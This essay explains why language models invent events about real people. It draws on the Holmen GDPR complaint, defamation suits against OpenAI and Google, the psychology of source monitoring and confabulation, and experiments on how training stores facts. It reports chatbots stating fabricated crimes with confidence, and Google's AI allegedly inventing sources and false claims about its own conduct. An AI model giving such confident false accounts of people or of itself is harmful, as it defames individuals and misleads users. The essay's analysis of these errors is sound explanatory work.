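# Why language models invent events about real people: confabulation and source monitoring

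## What goes wrong when a model describes a real person

Large language models, the programs behind chatbots such as OpenAI's ChatGPT, write text by repeatedly predicting what comes next. When someone asks a chatbot about a real person, it sometimes mixes correct facts with events that never happened and states both in the same tone. Psychologists have studied a similar error in people, who may remember a detail well but misjudge whether they read it, heard it or imagined it. Judging where a remembered detail came from is called source monitoring. The similarity suggests an explanation for why models invent things about people, as well as experiments that could disprove it.

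### The Holmen case

Arve Hjalmar Holmen is a Norwegian from Trondheim with three sons and no public role. Nobody has ever accused him of a crime. Some time before March 2025, he asked ChatGPT who Arve Hjalmar Holmen was. The reply described a father whose two boys, aged 7 and 10, had died in a pond near their home in Trondheim in December 2020. It added that he had murdered them both, tried to murder a third son, and received a 21-year sentence, and that the case had shocked the nation.

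The fullest account of the answer is noyb's *Complaint* (2025), which the Vienna privacy organisation filed on Holmen's behalf with Datatilsynet, Norway's data protection authority, on 20 March 2025. The crime, trial and sentence were false, but Holmen's home town and the number and sex of his children were correct. noyb also calls the age gap between the two boys in the story "eerily similar" to the real one, but it blacked out the real figure, so outsiders cannot judge how close the match was.

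It is unclear where ChatGPT got the true details. A Norwegian name makes a Norwegian city a reasonable guess, and Trondheim is one of the largest. Three sons would be harder to guess. The details might have come from a web page in the training text, from something Holmen had typed earlier, or from chance, and a single transcript is not enough to tell which.

noyb argued that OpenAI had broken Article 5(1)(d) of the GDPR, the European Union's data protection law, which obliges companies to keep personal data accurate and up to date. It asked the regulator to make OpenAI delete the output and adjust the model, to restrict OpenAI's use of Holmen's data in the meantime, and to consider a fine. By then the murder story had already stopped appearing. According to noyb's *AI hallucinations* (2025), a statement from the day of the filing, OpenAI had updated the model and ChatGPT now searched the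 internet when users asked who somebody was. The two changes came together, so nobody outside the company can tell which of them removed the story. DLN News (2025) reported that a couple of later searches for Holmen's name still brought up errors, but no killings.

No regulator has ruled on the complaint, and noyb's case page still listed it as pending some 20 months after the filing. The case has moved from Norway to Ireland, whose Data Protection Commission now handles it under a European rule that gives one national authority the lead on a company's cross-border cases. The rule applies to OpenAI because it set up an Irish company in February 2024, as the Cross-Border Data Forum explains. noyb had tried to prevent the move, arguing that the Dublin office employed mostly sales staff and made no substantive decisions about ChatGPT.

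### Four kinds of error

Errors about people differ in how much truth they contain, and it helps to sort them by what is real in each.

1. An invented event: the answer reports something that never happened.
2. Another person's deed: the event is real, but somebody else did it.
3. A reversed role: the person did take part in a real event, but on the other side of it, as when the witness to a fraud turns into the fraudster.
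4. An outdated fact: the statement used to be true, like a job the person has since left.

Sorting these errors matters because the link between a detail and its source fails differently in each. An invented event has no source. A deed that someone else did has a good source, but it is about the wrong person. When a role is reversed, the source may be about the right person, but the answer confuses who did what to whom. An outdated fact has a sound source and lacks only a date.

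Sorting an actual case takes investigation, however. The Holmen answer looks like an invented event, but if the pond deaths turned out to come from a real crime in another family, it would belong under another person's deed. In another case, ChatGPT told a journalist that a lawsuit accused Mark Walters, an American radio host, of embezzling money from a gun-rights foundation. Haynes Boone's *Defamation in the AI Age* recounts that the lawsuit existed, but Walters was not a party to it and nobody had accused him of embezzlement. ChatGPT had invented his role in a real event, which puts the case somewhere between the first kind and the third. In April 2024, noyb filed a complaint about a wrong birth date. A birth date is not an event, but the error resembles the first kind if no document ever gave that date.

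### What is at stake in court

Robby Starbuck, a conservative activist from Tennessee, sued Google for defamation in Delaware in October 2025. His complaint, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC* (2025), alleges that people who asked Google's AI products about him received an outrageously false "biography". The suit rests on 22 alleged outputs from August to October 2025. He says these included false claims that he had committed sexual assault, had a criminal record, had abused an ex-wife who does not exist, and had shot a man in the leg. He also alleges that the AI made up its sources. A Google spokesperson replied that most of the allegations concerned Bard, an earlier chatbot whose errors the company had addressed in 2023, and that a creative user can prompt a chatbot into saying something misleading, according to ABA Journal's *Google's AI platforms spread 'radioactive lies' about conservative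 activist, suit says*. The first part of that reply fits poorly with the dates of the 22 outputs. On 24 July 2026, the judge refused to dismiss the case (Adams, 2026, *Robert Starbuck v. Google LLC*). She did not find that the allegations are true. At this stage, a Delaware court accepts a plaintiff's well-pleaded facts and asks only whether he could conceivably win. The case can now move to discovery, in which both sides must hand over evidence, and *Defamation by AI Hallucination* (Calvert, 2026) still treated it as a live suit in September 2026.

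Starbuck's case relies partly on statements Google's AI allegedly generated about itself, including that it had given false statements about him to 2,843,917 users and that Google had deliberately built in a bias against people like him. Google objected that he wants the court to believe the AI's statements about Google but not those about him. Adams let both allegations stand for now, since she had no evidence about what the system can and cannot report. Outside a courtroom, there is good reason to doubt such statements, because a chatbot's reply about its past conversations is more generated text and counts as a record only if the system looked one up. Evidence was decisive in Walters's own suit against OpenAI, which a Georgia court threw out in May 2025 after discovery had established what warnings the journalist saw. In another case, James Keene, who describes himself as a former FBI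 operative, alleges that Google's search summaries described him as serving a life sentence for murder, according to Bot Mutiny's *Keene Amends Defamation Suit Against Google* (2026).

### How a model produces an answer

In a passage that noyb quotes, OpenAI explains that a model learns how words tend to appear together and uses this to predict the next likely word, then the one after that. The units are, strictly, tokens: whole words, fragments of words or punctuation marks. A common word usually takes one token and a rare surname may take several. At each step the model assigns a probability to every token in its vocabulary, the software picks one and adds it to the text, and the cycle repeats. For a question $q$ and an answer made of tokens $x_1,\dots,x_n$, the probability of the whole answer is

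$$P(x_1,\dots,x_n \mid q)=\prod_{t=1}^{n} P(x_t \mid q, x_1,\dots,x_{t-1}).$$

Each factor depends on the question and the text written so far. None of the factors represents whether a claim is true or which document it came from, so true sentences are favoured only to the extent that they are also likely. Most chatbots also pick tokens partly at random, favouring the probable ones, so the same question can produce different answers, and Holmen saw one of many possible replies.

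The probabilities depend on the model's weights, which are billions of numbers that are set during training and normally stay fixed while people use the chatbot. Anything the model retains about Holmen from its training is stored in these weights. When somebody types his name, the model uses the weights to compute activations, which are the numbers produced as that particular input passes through the layers of the network.

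Training has two main stages, pre-training and fine-tuning. In pre-training, developers run the model over an enormous body of text and adjust the weights to make each actual next token more probable, which means minimising the sum of $-\log P(x_t \mid x_1,\dots,x_{t-1})$ over the text. The result is a base model, which continues documents. Given the question about Holmen, it might write an answer, or it might write five more questions of the same sort. Fine-tuning trains the base model further on a smaller, more selective set of material, such as sample conversations or answers that people have rated, and turns it into a chat assistant that replies to users' questions. The fine-tuning that noyb wants from OpenAI is the same operation, aimed at one man's data. A product like ChatGPT also has parts outside the weights, such as web search, so its answers can change without any change in what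 the model has stored.

Researchers who want to look inside a model often use a probe, a small classifier that reads some property off the activations. Suppose they collect a few thousand statements about people, label each one true or false, and record the activation vector $h$ that the model computes while processing each statement. A simple probe then learns a vector $w$ and a number $b$ such that

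$$p(\text{false}) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-(w\cdot h+b)}}$$

comes out high for the false statements and low for the true ones. If the probe also works on statements it has not met before, the activations carry information that goes along with falsehood. It does not follow that the model makes any use of this information when it writes.

The usual score for a probe is the AUROC (area under the receiver operating characteristic curve), which is the chance that the probe scores a randomly chosen false detail higher than a randomly chosen true one. Guessing gives 0.5 and perfect separation gives 1.0. Four false details and five true ones make 20 false-true pairs, so a probe that ranks 17 of them correctly scores 0.85. When errors are rare, a probe with a good AUROC can still raise many false alarms. If 50 of 1,000 details are false, a probe that flags 90% of the false ones and 10% of the true ones catches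 45 errors and raises 95 false alarms.

### Hallucination or confabulation

The standard term for a model's false output is "hallucination", but some writers prefer "confabulation", another term from psychiatry. The clinical definition cited in *Confabulation* (Sui, Duede and colleagues, 2024) is a false memory generated without the intention of deceit. The paper collects three reasons for preferring this word. First, a hallucination is a false perception, so the term hints that a model has senses or even consciousness, whereas confabulation concerns what someone recounts. Second, "confabulation" is more neutral towards people with mental illness and signals that nobody meant to deceive. Third, healthy people also confabulate when they fill gaps in an ordinary memory without noticing. Sui and colleagues concede that both words compare a machine to a person and that many researchers use them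 interchangeably.

"Confabulation" is the better word for errors about real people, because these are errors in an account of the past. Applied to a model, it means a fluent false statement that the model has no support for. This definition excludes outdated facts, which once had support.

Sui and colleagues go further and treat confabulation as a pull towards storytelling. The Holmen answer, with its pond and its grieving town, does read like a story. They trained a classifier to score how story-like a text is, from 0 to 1, and ran it on three collections of dialogue. Replies labelled as hallucinated scored higher on average than truthful ones in all three: 0.620 against 0.518 in the first, 0.658 against 0.561 in the second, and 0.655 against 0.638 in the third. This is thin evidence about models in particular, because people wrote the replies in the first collection and the second mixes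 human and machine writing. The third is the only one in which a chatbot wrote all the hallucinated replies, and the gap there is just 0.017.

### The source-monitoring hypothesis

Applied to language models, the hypothesis is roughly that training leaves a model with much of what documents said but little usable record of provenance, meaning which document said what. On this account, when the model writes about a person, it generates three kinds of detail in the same way: a fact from that person's own web page, a crime from a report about someone else, and a detail that no document ever contained. Nothing marks the invented detail as different from the fact, so both read equally smoothly.

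A simpler alternative is that the model may have had almost no information about Holmen. If its training favoured a full answer over an admission of ignorance, it may have filled the gap with details typical of Norwegian news stories about little-known men. In that case, there was no source to lose track of. This is quite plausible for a private citizen. The source-monitoring account looks stronger when a model attributes one person's deed to another, because the error draws on a real document. Both explanations could apply, and we can't determine from anecdotes how much each contributes.

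Knowing whether a model's weights keep any trace of where a statement came from would help settle the question. If they do, the fault lies in how the model uses that trace, and if they don't, the model has no source information to monitor.

People monitor their sources by weighing how vivid a memory is or asking themselves who could have told them. A model might make no such check while it writes. Its activations could differ between supported and unsupported details, and it could still write both with equal assurance. A probe could detect the difference in such a model, so the hypothesis also needs evidence that the difference affects the output.

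Errors like these may be hard to correct. In the birth-date case, OpenAI told noyb that it could not correct the data, only block it on certain prompts. Blocking doesn't change the model's weights, and neither does web search, which adds documents to the input. Fine-tuning does change them, and noyb has asked for it, along with deletion of the false output. But if ChatGPT made up the story of the murders as it responded, using Holmen's name and common patterns in crime reporting, the weights may contain no stored statement about him to delete.

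## How people judge where a memory came from

The hypothesis about language models draws on a theory of human memory that the psychologist Marcia Johnson and her colleagues have developed since the early 1980s. On the constructive view of memory, people make sense of what they hear by adding general knowledge to it, and they may later remember the additions as part of the original. Johnson recalls in the Association for Psychological Science's *Presidential Column* that she kept wondering why, if people add so much, they don't make things up all the time. She and Carol Raye began to study reality monitoring, which is how people tell real events from imagined ones.

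Johnson and Raye published their model in 1981. In *Source Monitoring* (1993), Johnson, Hashtroudi and Lindsay set out a broader framework that covers every kind of source. It applies to a witness who confuses a newspaper report of an accident with what they saw, and to a reader who comes to believe something they read in a novel.

### Working out a source

According to the framework, people infer where a memory came from using what it contains when they recall it, because the memory carries no label recording its source. *Monitoring what is real* (Garrison, Bond and colleagues, 2017), which Johnson co-wrote, describes the clues people use. These are sensory details, such as a colour or the pitch of a voice, contextual details, such as the place and time, and the memory's meaning and the emotion attached to it. People also use traces of their own thinking, which psychologists call cognitive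 operations. Someone who remembers the sound of a news story but no pictures will probably conclude that they heard it on the radio.

Johnson and Raye's model concerns the choice between "it happened" and "I imagined it". Memories of real events tend to have more sensory and contextual detail, and memories of imagined events tend to have more traces of the effort that went into imagining them. People weigh these features against each other, which one can write in simplified form as

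$$E = w_s S + w_c C - w_o O,$$

where $S$ is the amount of sensory detail, $C$ the amount of context, $O$ the trace of cognitive operations, and each $w$ the weight a person gives to that clue. If $E$ is above some threshold, the person judges that the event happened. People may also compare a memory with similar ones whose origin they already know.

A rule like this leads to predictable errors. If people hear a speaker say some words and imagine the same speaker saying others, they later claim to have heard more of the imagined words than if they had imagined them in their own voice. Imagining the speaker's voice gives the memory sensory detail similar to that of words they actually heard. A low threshold also causes errors, because people then mistake even a faint mental image for something they saw.

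Garrison and colleagues tested the theory on 45 young adults, using 288 familiar word pairs. Participants either saw or heard a whole pair, such as "Laurel and Hardy", or were given only "Laurel and" and had to supply "Hardy". They then said the complete pair aloud or silently to themselves. Later, when given the first word again, they judged whether they had perceived the second word, imagined it, or never encountered the pair.

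Participants were good at recognising the pairs they had completed themselves, scoring 89.8% after a correction for false alarms, against 82.8% for pairs presented whole. But recognising a word is different from remembering where it came from. Participants judged the source less accurately for pairs they had heard than for pairs they had seen. The researchers expected this, because a word spoken in the head is more like a word heard than a word read. Participants were also less accurate about source when they had said the pair silently. They mistook imagined words for perceived ones more often than the reverse.

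One proposed reason for this tendency is that people believe they would remember making something up. When they don't remember any effort to invent an idea, they conclude that it came from outside. People are therefore most likely to mistake an idea for fact when it comes to mind easily.

The judgements described so far are quick and mostly automatic, but people can also check a memory deliberately. An encyclopedia entry, also titled *Source Monitoring*, uses the example of a vivid memory of Frank talking to Paul at a party. Suppose a woman with this memory can picture the two men by the window and hear Frank laughing, and has no sense of having worked any of it out. She concludes at once that she saw it. Then she remembers that Frank was out of town that weekend. She cannot have seen him there, however vivid the memory is, so she has to look for another source. Paul may have told her about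 a conversation with Frank, which she pictured as he spoke, or she may have seen the two men at another party.

Her quick judgement used only the qualities of the memory. Her slower one needed a second memory and some reasoning. Other people often use outside evidence at this stage, such as a train ticket or a friend's account. Slower judgement takes effort, so people mostly save it for when a mistake would be serious.

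The explanation that she pictured what Paul told her has some experimental support. In two experiments, Henkel, Franklin and Johnson (2000), in *Cross-modal confusions between perceived and imagined events*, compared events that people had heard, pictured, or both. False memories of seeing an event were most common when people had both heard and pictured it. The real sound apparently made the imagined sight more convincing, so the true part of a memory can make a false part more believable.

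### Names that become famous overnight

A familiar name can mislead people in much the same way. Jacoby, Woloshyn and Kelley (1989), in *Becoming Famous Without Being Recognized*, had psychology students read names from a screen and later judge which names in a larger set were famous. Some names were not famous, like Sebastian Weisdorf. Others were moderately famous, like Christopher Wren, chosen so that most students would know the name but few could say what the person had done.

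In one experiment, 64 students read a list of names. Half the names were famous, so remembering that a name had been on the list was no help in judging whether it was famous. Some students gave the names their full attention, while others read them while listening to a stream of digits for runs of three odd numbers. The distracted students were much worse at remembering which names they had read. They later recognised 43% of those names and wrongly "recognised" 13% of new ones, compared with 65% and 4% for students with full attention. Yet reading a non-famous name made it more likely to seem famous later, by almost exactly the same amount in both groups.

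The researchers then changed the task so that remembering where they had seen a name would protect people from the error. Every name on the reading list was now non-famous, and the students knew this before the fame test. Anyone who remembered reading "Sebastian Weisdorf" on the list could rule him out. Forty students took part in a version with distraction during reading, and 32 in a version with distraction during the fame test.

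| Experiment | Full attention: new names | Full attention: names read earlier | Distracted: new names | Distracted: names read earlier |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mixed list, distraction while reading | 13% | 25% | 14% | 25% |
| Non-famous list, distraction while reading | 31% | 19% | 17% | 27% |
| Non-famous list, distraction while judging | 18% | 13% | 14% | 28% |

*Share of non-famous names that students judged famous, from Jacoby and colleagues.*

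In both versions, students with full attention were less likely to call a name famous if they had read it earlier, while distracted students were more likely to. Reading had made the names familiar, and because the distracted students didn't remember seeing them on the list, they mistook this familiarity for fame. In earlier work, Jacoby's group had found that a longer delay between reading and judging could have a similar effect.

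The students who were distracted during the fame test had read the names with full attention. They had presumably stored what they needed to identify the source, but could not retrieve it while also listening for digits. So a memory system can hold information about a source and still make a source error, a possibility that also matters for language models.

The size of the effect depends on the set-up. The researchers told students that nobody would ask them what a famous person had done, which encouraged them to go by familiarity. They also dropped 11 students from the last version for doing badly on the listening task, more than a third of those who had judged fame while distracted. Not all psychologists explain the effect by source monitoring. *Substance abuse and susceptibility to false memory formation* (Caetano, Pinho and colleagues, 2023) reviews theories of false memory and treats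 Jacoby's own explanation as a separate theory. On that account, a person processes a name easily because they came across it recently, and attributes the ease to the wrong cause.

### Remembering a word nobody said

People can also remember something that had no outside source. Roediger and McDermott (1995), in *Creating False Memories*, revived a largely forgotten method that the psychologist James Deese had published in 1959. The method, now called the Deese-Roediger-McDermott method, uses lists of words related to one missing word. The list for "chair", for example, includes *table*, *sit*, *legs*, *seat* and *sofa*, but not *chair*.

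Roediger read six such lists, of 12 words each, to 36 students. After each list, the students wrote down the words they could remember, with instructions not to guess. They recalled 65% of the words they had heard, and they wrote down the missing word for 40% of the lists. Other wrong words turned up for only 14% of the lists, so the students were not guessing wildly. On a later recognition test, they accepted 86% of the words they had heard, 84% of the missing words, and 2% of unrelated words. They were sure 58% of the time that the missing word had been on the list.

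In a second experiment, 30 students heard longer lists, and false recall rose to 55%. This time, whenever students recognised a word, they also said whether they remembered hearing it, perhaps along with the speaker's voice or the word before it, or just knew it had been there. For lists they had already tried to recall, students accepted 81% of the missing words and claimed to remember hearing 72% of those. For lists they had heard but not tried to recall, they accepted 72% and claimed to remember hearing 53% of those. When they had never heard the related list, they accepted only 16%.

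Roediger and McDermott suggest a source-monitoring error as one possible explanation. The words *bed*, *rest* and *tired* may make a listener think of *sleep*, and the listener later mistakes this thought for a word from the tape. Deese's data support the first step, because the more readily the words on a list made other people think of the missing word, the more often it appeared in recall (the correlation was 0.87). One student noticed that the lists seemed designed to make her think of a missing word, and she was the only participant who never falsely recalled one. The researchers replaced her data, and one person proves little, but her result is what one would expect if knowing the source of a thought protects against the error.

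Other explanations also fit the results. According to fuzzy-trace theory, people store the exact words and the general theme separately, and the theme lasts longer. A person who remembers only the theme "words about sleeping" will accept *sleep* even if they never thought of it while listening. It is also unsettled when the association has to arise. Dewhurst, Knott and Howe investigated whether associations that arise during the test can also produce the error, in which case there would be no earlier thought to misattribute. The 40% and 55% figures are not general rates of false memory, because Roediger and McDermott chose lists that had worked especially well for Deese. In *Norms for word lists that create false memories*, Stadler, Roediger and McDermott tested 36 lists built to produce false memories and found that some worked much better than others.

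### Asking people about the source

If people misjudge sources because they rely on a quick impression, a question that makes them think about the source should reduce their errors. Lindsay and Johnson tested this in 1989 on the misinformation effect, in which people who read something misleading about an event later report it as part of the event. Elizabeth Loftus, who had done much of the research on the effect, had argued that the new information overwrites the old memory. If she was right, better questions could not recover the original memory.

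*And That's the Way It Was?* (Nuest, 1993) describes two experiments by Lindsay and Johnson. Participants looked at a picture and then read a text about it. Half read an accurate text, and half read one that mentioned objects that were not in the picture. They then took a surprise memory test in one of two forms. Some participants answered yes or no to whether each object had been in the picture. The others said whether it had been in the picture, the text, both or neither. The misleading text produced the usual errors on the yes/no test, but the effect disappeared on the source test.

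Lindsay and Johnson ran the experiment again to test two other explanations for the results. The yes/no group might have known that an object came only from the text, but trusted the text and said yes. The instructions for the source test might also have worked as a warning, since they mentioned objects that appeared only in the text. This time, Lindsay and Johnson asked the yes/no group whether they *remembered seeing* each object, removed the warning from the other group's instructions, and got the same results.

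Both experiments tested people soon after they had read the text, whereas witnesses may testify months or years later. For a master's thesis, Nuest repeated the second experiment with a one-week delay, and the source question still prevented the effect. People with strong visual imagery remembered the picture better but were also more open to the misleading suggestions, perhaps because they had pictured the objects while reading.

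Asking people about the source of a memory seems to help only when the memory still contains some clue to where it came from. In four experiments published in 1994, Gales and McCarthy and their colleagues warned participants that the text might be misleading and asked them to report separately what they had seen and what they had read. Participants still sometimes recalled details suggested by the text as things they had seen. They also remembered fewer of the original details that the text had contradicted, which suggests that the text had damaged some of the memory as well as confusing them about sources.

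### Confabulation after brain damage

The people in these experiments were healthy, but some kinds of brain damage cause more serious false memories, which are what neurologists usually mean by confabulation. Dalla Barba and La Corte (2015), in *A neurophenomenological model for the role of the hippocampus in temporal consciousness*, describe a patient, MG, who was waiting for a brain scan. He told the radiologist that he had come to the hospital with a friend who needed to see a neurologist, and that the neurologist had noticed MG had problems too and sent him for a scan. The friend did not exist, but the story made sense and the radiologist suspected nothing.

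Most confabulations are plausible in this way. In the studies that Dalla Barba and La Corte review, fewer than 5% were bizarre or fantastic. Patients typically take something they used to do regularly and report it as a particular event. A 67-year-old woman, asked how her illness had begun, gave an answer that would be unremarkable from a child. She said that she had had a bad sore throat and couldn't go to school, so her mother called the doctor.

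Clinicians often divide confabulations into provoked and spontaneous ones. A provoked confabulation is a reply to a question or an error on a memory test, and healthy people sometimes make them. A spontaneous one comes without prompting. The psychiatrist Michael Kopelman introduced these terms to replace an older division between "momentary" and "fantastic" confabulation, as Caetano and colleagues recount. The new labels describe what prompts a statement instead of how odd it is. Some cases don't fit neatly under either label, and patients who confabulate when questioned tend to do so spontaneously as well.

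In *Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Schnider (2013) concentrates on patients who act on their confabulations. One was a retired psychiatrist in hospital after a blood vessel burst in her brain. She believed she was working there and kept leaving her therapy sessions to see patients. Another, a young lawyer with an inflamed brain, searched desperately for her files because she thought the court was expecting her. Such patients also have severe memory loss and are wrong about the date, where they are and why they are there.

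### Rival explanations

The source-monitoring framework explains many of these cases fairly naturally. A patient who recalls an old event with too little information about when it happened may take it for a recent one, as the woman with the sore throat seems to have done. Garrison and colleagues suggest that stranger confabulations arise when patients fail to recognise a passing thought as their own. In both cases, a check that should have caught the mistake fails.

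Some evidence that confabulating patients fail to check their memories comes from statements unrelated to their own lives. People often agree that Moses took two animals of each kind onto the Ark, although they know it was Noah. *Memory monitoring failure in confabulation* (2010) used this semantic illusion to compare confabulating patients with non-confabulating patients and healthy controls. Across the false statements, the wrong word ranged from closely related to the right one, as Moses is to Noah, to completely unrelated. All three groups accepted more false statements when the wrong word was closely related. Both patient groups had more trouble with related words than the controls did, but only the confabulating patients also accepted unusually many statements with unrelated words.

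This is good evidence that confabulating patients fail to reject answers they know enough to reject, but weaker evidence that the problem is source monitoring in particular. Nobody asked the patients where they had learned about the Ark, and they could have corrected the statement without remembering where. They might have trouble checking the content of a statement but no particular trouble identifying sources.

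Schnider rejects the source-monitoring explanation for patients who act on their confabulations. In his view, these patients have lost an early, unconscious filter that separates memories that apply now from memories that don't. He tests this filter with a long series of pictures, some of them repeated. The patient has to say whether each picture has already appeared in the current run. The first run is easy, because any picture that looks familiar must be a repeat. The second run shows the same pictures in a new order. All of them now look familiar, so the patient needs to sense whether a picture has appeared in this run or only in the previous one.

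Healthy people do this with little effort, and patients with memory loss who don't confabulate do no worse on later runs than on the first. But patients who confuse memory with present reality say "yes" to more and more pictures that have not yet appeared in the current run, even after a break of 30 to 60 minutes. Individual patients stopped confabulating as their performance on this task recovered. These patients have damage to the back of the orbitofrontal cortex, which lies above the eyes, or to areas directly connected with it. In healthy people, recordings of the brain's electrical activity show a distinct response to the critical pictures after 200 to 300 milliseconds, before the person consciously recognises them.

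Schnider argues that the task differs from a source-memory test, even though both involve telling one occasion from another. Ordinary source-memory tests take conscious effort, involve a different part of the frontal lobes, and do not predict which patients will act on false memories. On this view, the psychiatrist cannot sense that her working life is over, and knowing exactly when she last treated a patient would not help. Schnider's explanation fits her behaviour better than source monitoring does. It explains less well the false statements about the Ark, which are not about the present, and it was never meant to cover every provoked error.

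Dalla Barba and La Corte instead trace confabulation to a disturbed sense of personal time. Their patients mistake habits for unique events when thinking about the past, the present and the future. One man wanted to finish a testing session because he had to buy clothes, and tried to leave his room for a taxi that he said was waiting. Dalla Barba and La Corte place this sense of time in the hippocampus, a structure deep in the brain that is essential for forming new memories. Their theory implies that patients need at least part of a working hippocampus to confabulate, and they cite a review of 79 cases in which none had damage there. But Schnider reports that even people with extensive damage to the hippocampus can confabulate. More brain scans of patients could settle the disagreement.

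An older idea is that patients invent things to fill gaps in their memory and avoid embarrassment. A related proposal is that they remember their lives as better than they are because their real situation is painful. In *No Influence of Positive Emotion on Orbitofrontal Reality Filtering*, Liverani, Manuel and colleagues (2016) tested whether pleasant material affects Schnider's filter. They gave the repeated-picture task to 19 healthy people, using both pleasant and neutral photographs. Participants did slightly worse on the pleasant ones, but the electrical response linked to the filter was equally strong for both. This counts against the idea that good feelings switch off the filter. Because the participants were healthy, the study doesn't show whether a patient's wish to be well or at work influences which false memories they produce.

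*Effectiveness of a neuropsychological treatment for confabulations after brain injury* (Triviño, Ródenas and colleagues, 2017) tested a treatment of nine sessions over three weeks on confabulating patients in Granada. In each session, patients learned 12 items, tried to recall them, and then heard which answers were right and which were wrong. The ten patients in the treatment group confabulated less and gave more correct answers afterwards. The ten on a waiting list did not improve while they waited, but the five who were later treated did. Triviño and colleagues concluded that the fault lies early in retrieval and that later, deliberate checking is largely intact, which conflicts with theories that attribute confabulation to a failure of that checking. But the treatment was meant to train attention, memory search and checking together, so its success does not show which of them was impaired.

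### Saying "I don't know"

The idea that patients fill gaps is easy to test, because someone who cannot tolerate a gap should invent an answer even when nobody could be expected to know it. The interview that Triviño and colleagues used to select their patients includes questions to which the right answer is "I don't know", such as what the patient did on 13 March 1985, who won the World Cup in 1977 (football had none that year), and what the made-up word "adikapo" means.

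Clinicians often report that confabulating patients do sometimes say "I don't know", even patients who will readily describe a dinner they never ate. If so, the patients can recognise some kinds of ignorance, and a general urge to fill gaps cannot fully explain their confabulation. They may confabulate mainly when a question brings something to mind, such as an old routine, and admit ignorance when nothing comes. The evidence would be stronger with reliable figures for how often these patients and healthy people of the same age say "I don't know".

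The Granada patients' overall scores loosely fit this picture. They averaged 18 on a 60-question interview. If each point stands for one confabulated answer, they did not confabulate on about 42 questions, even though all of them were confused enough to act on their false beliefs, for example by trying to go to work or do housework.

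## What training stores about a person, and what happens to the source

Some of Jacoby's students had probably stored where they first read a name but could not retrieve it while listening for digits. A language model might also store sources it can't retrieve, or its training might have left no record of them. Most of what a model stores about people comes from pre-training, so that is where to look for such a record.

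### Many documents, one set of weights

Pre-training lowers the sum of $-\log P$ over the training text, known as the loss, in many small steps. Each step uses a batch of documents $d_1,\dots,d_k$ and changes all the weights at once. The basic change is

$$\Delta\theta = -\eta\sum_{i=1}^{k}\nabla_\theta L(d_i),$$

where $\theta$ stands for all the weights, $L(d)$ is the loss on document $d$, $\nabla_\theta L(d)$ is the direction in which that loss rises fastest, and $\eta$ is a small step size.

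Suppose a local newspaper reports that a woman rows for her town, and her employer's website describes her as an accountant. Training on each document adjusts the model's weights to make that document's wording more likely. The software adds these adjustments together, and later documents change the same weights again. A sum doesn't record its parts, since 12 could be 5 plus 7 or 4 plus 8. With billions of weights, traces of a single document may well survive, but the training objective doesn't require it. The loss falls when the model predicts the words of the newspaper report, and being able to name the newspaper lowers it further only if the name is among those words.

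A model predicts text better if it recognizes the kind of source, because a court judgment continues differently from a fan page. According to *The SMeL Test* (2025), a benchmark of how models judge information from different sources, developers train models on undifferentiated text without metadata (facts about a document, such as its web address). So a model must tell sources apart mainly by superficial style. It might register that a sentence reads like a crime report but keep no record of which report it came from.

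### Experiments with invented people

Outsiders rarely know which documents about a real person a commercial model was trained on. Some researchers therefore invent people, so that they can control every sentence about those people in the training data. Allen-Zhu and Li (2023), in Part 3.1 of *Physics of Language Models*, invented 100,000 people with unique names. Each had a birth date, birth city, university, field of study, employer and employer's city. They chose these details at random, except for the employer's city, which depended on the employer, so a model could not work out a person's birthday from their university.

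*Physics of Language Models*, Part 3.2 (2023), describes models that were trained on short biographies, fine-tuned on questions about some of the people, and then asked about the rest. A model trained on one biography per person, with the sentences in a fixed order, extracted only 9.7% of the facts correctly. With five differently worded and shuffled biographies per person, accuracy rose above 96.6%. The first model had memorised the text but could not use the facts in it to answer questions. Mixing questions into the pre-training text also raised accuracy on single biographies, to above 85%.

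When training texts present a fact about a person in varied ways, a model apparently links the fact to the person's name instead of to a particular sequence of sentences. This makes the fact usable but may also detach it from any one document. If so, the facts a model can recall most flexibly are also the ones least connected to a source.

Keeping sources would take up space, too. Allen-Zhu and Li (2024), in Part 3.3 of *Physics of Language Models*, estimated how much a model can store in bits, where one bit settles one yes-or-no question. Their models stored about 2 bits per weight when each fact appeared 1,000 times in training, and about 1 bit when it appeared 100 times. One invented biography holds about 47.6 bits, including 16 for the birth date. Picking out one document among a billion takes about 30 bits, so on this rough calculation, a label identifying the exact source of a birth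 date would need nearly twice as much space as the date. A coarser label that identified one of five collections would need much less space, about 2.3 bits.

Allen-Zhu and Li also tested how a source label affects storage. They mixed the biographies they wanted a model to learn with seven times as much junk, which consisted of biographies of 100 million other invented people, each of whom rarely appeared more than once. After 100 exposures to each useful fact, the model's capacity for useful facts was as little as a twentieth of what it was without junk. When they put one special token at the start of every useful biography, capacity fell only by half. They compare this to writing "wikipedia.org" above every Wikipedia paragraph. The model learned to prioritize text after the token without being told to.

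So a source label can change what a model stores. But the researchers measured how much the model had learned about people, and a model could benefit from a label during training without being able to report it afterwards.

### Confident guesses about strangers

A model also has to respond to names that were not in its training data. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, adapted the invented biographies to track this during training. They trained a small model on biographies of 64,000 people and tested it with sentence patterns it had not yet seen for those people, so it could not succeed by reciting memorized sentences.

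The model learned in three stages. It first learned how common each birthplace or university was overall. Its performance then plateaued, and the plateau lasted longer when there were more people in the training data. It began to link particular facts to particular names only after the plateau.

The researchers also tested the model on 16,000 people who were absent from its training. For these people, a model does best by spreading its probability according to the overall frequencies. With 300 equally common universities, an even spread gives a loss of $\ln 300 \approx 5.7$. A model that puts half its probability on one university chosen at random has an average loss of about 6.4, because that choice is nearly always wrong. A loss above the even-spread value therefore indicates overconfidence.

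The model's loss on people absent from its training data rose above that baseline shortly after the plateau, as it began to learn facts about the people in the data. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that these confident errors may be the counterpart of accurate recall. The model was still less confident about people absent from the data than about those in it, so its probabilities partly indicated whether a name had appeared in training.

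It is unclear where the wrong answers came from. Zucchet and colleagues suggest that facts about people in the training set may shape the predictions about strangers, but they leave open which people matter and what makes two names similar. If an answer about a stranger draws on someone with a similar name, the model is closer to misattributing that person's deed than to inventing one, but if the answer draws on hundreds of people at once, there is no particular source to confuse.

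The same experiments are relevant to noyb's request that OpenAI fine-tune its model to correct what it generates about Holmen. When Zucchet and colleagues fine-tuned their model on new people, it lost much of its accuracy on the old ones within a few hundred training steps, faster than it learned the new facts. Including some of the old biographies reduced the damage but did not prevent the initial drop. Fine-tuning on people already in the model's training data caused no collapse, and raised accuracy on those who had appeared less often from about 50% to nearly 70%. A correction may therefore be safer when the model already has some information about the person.

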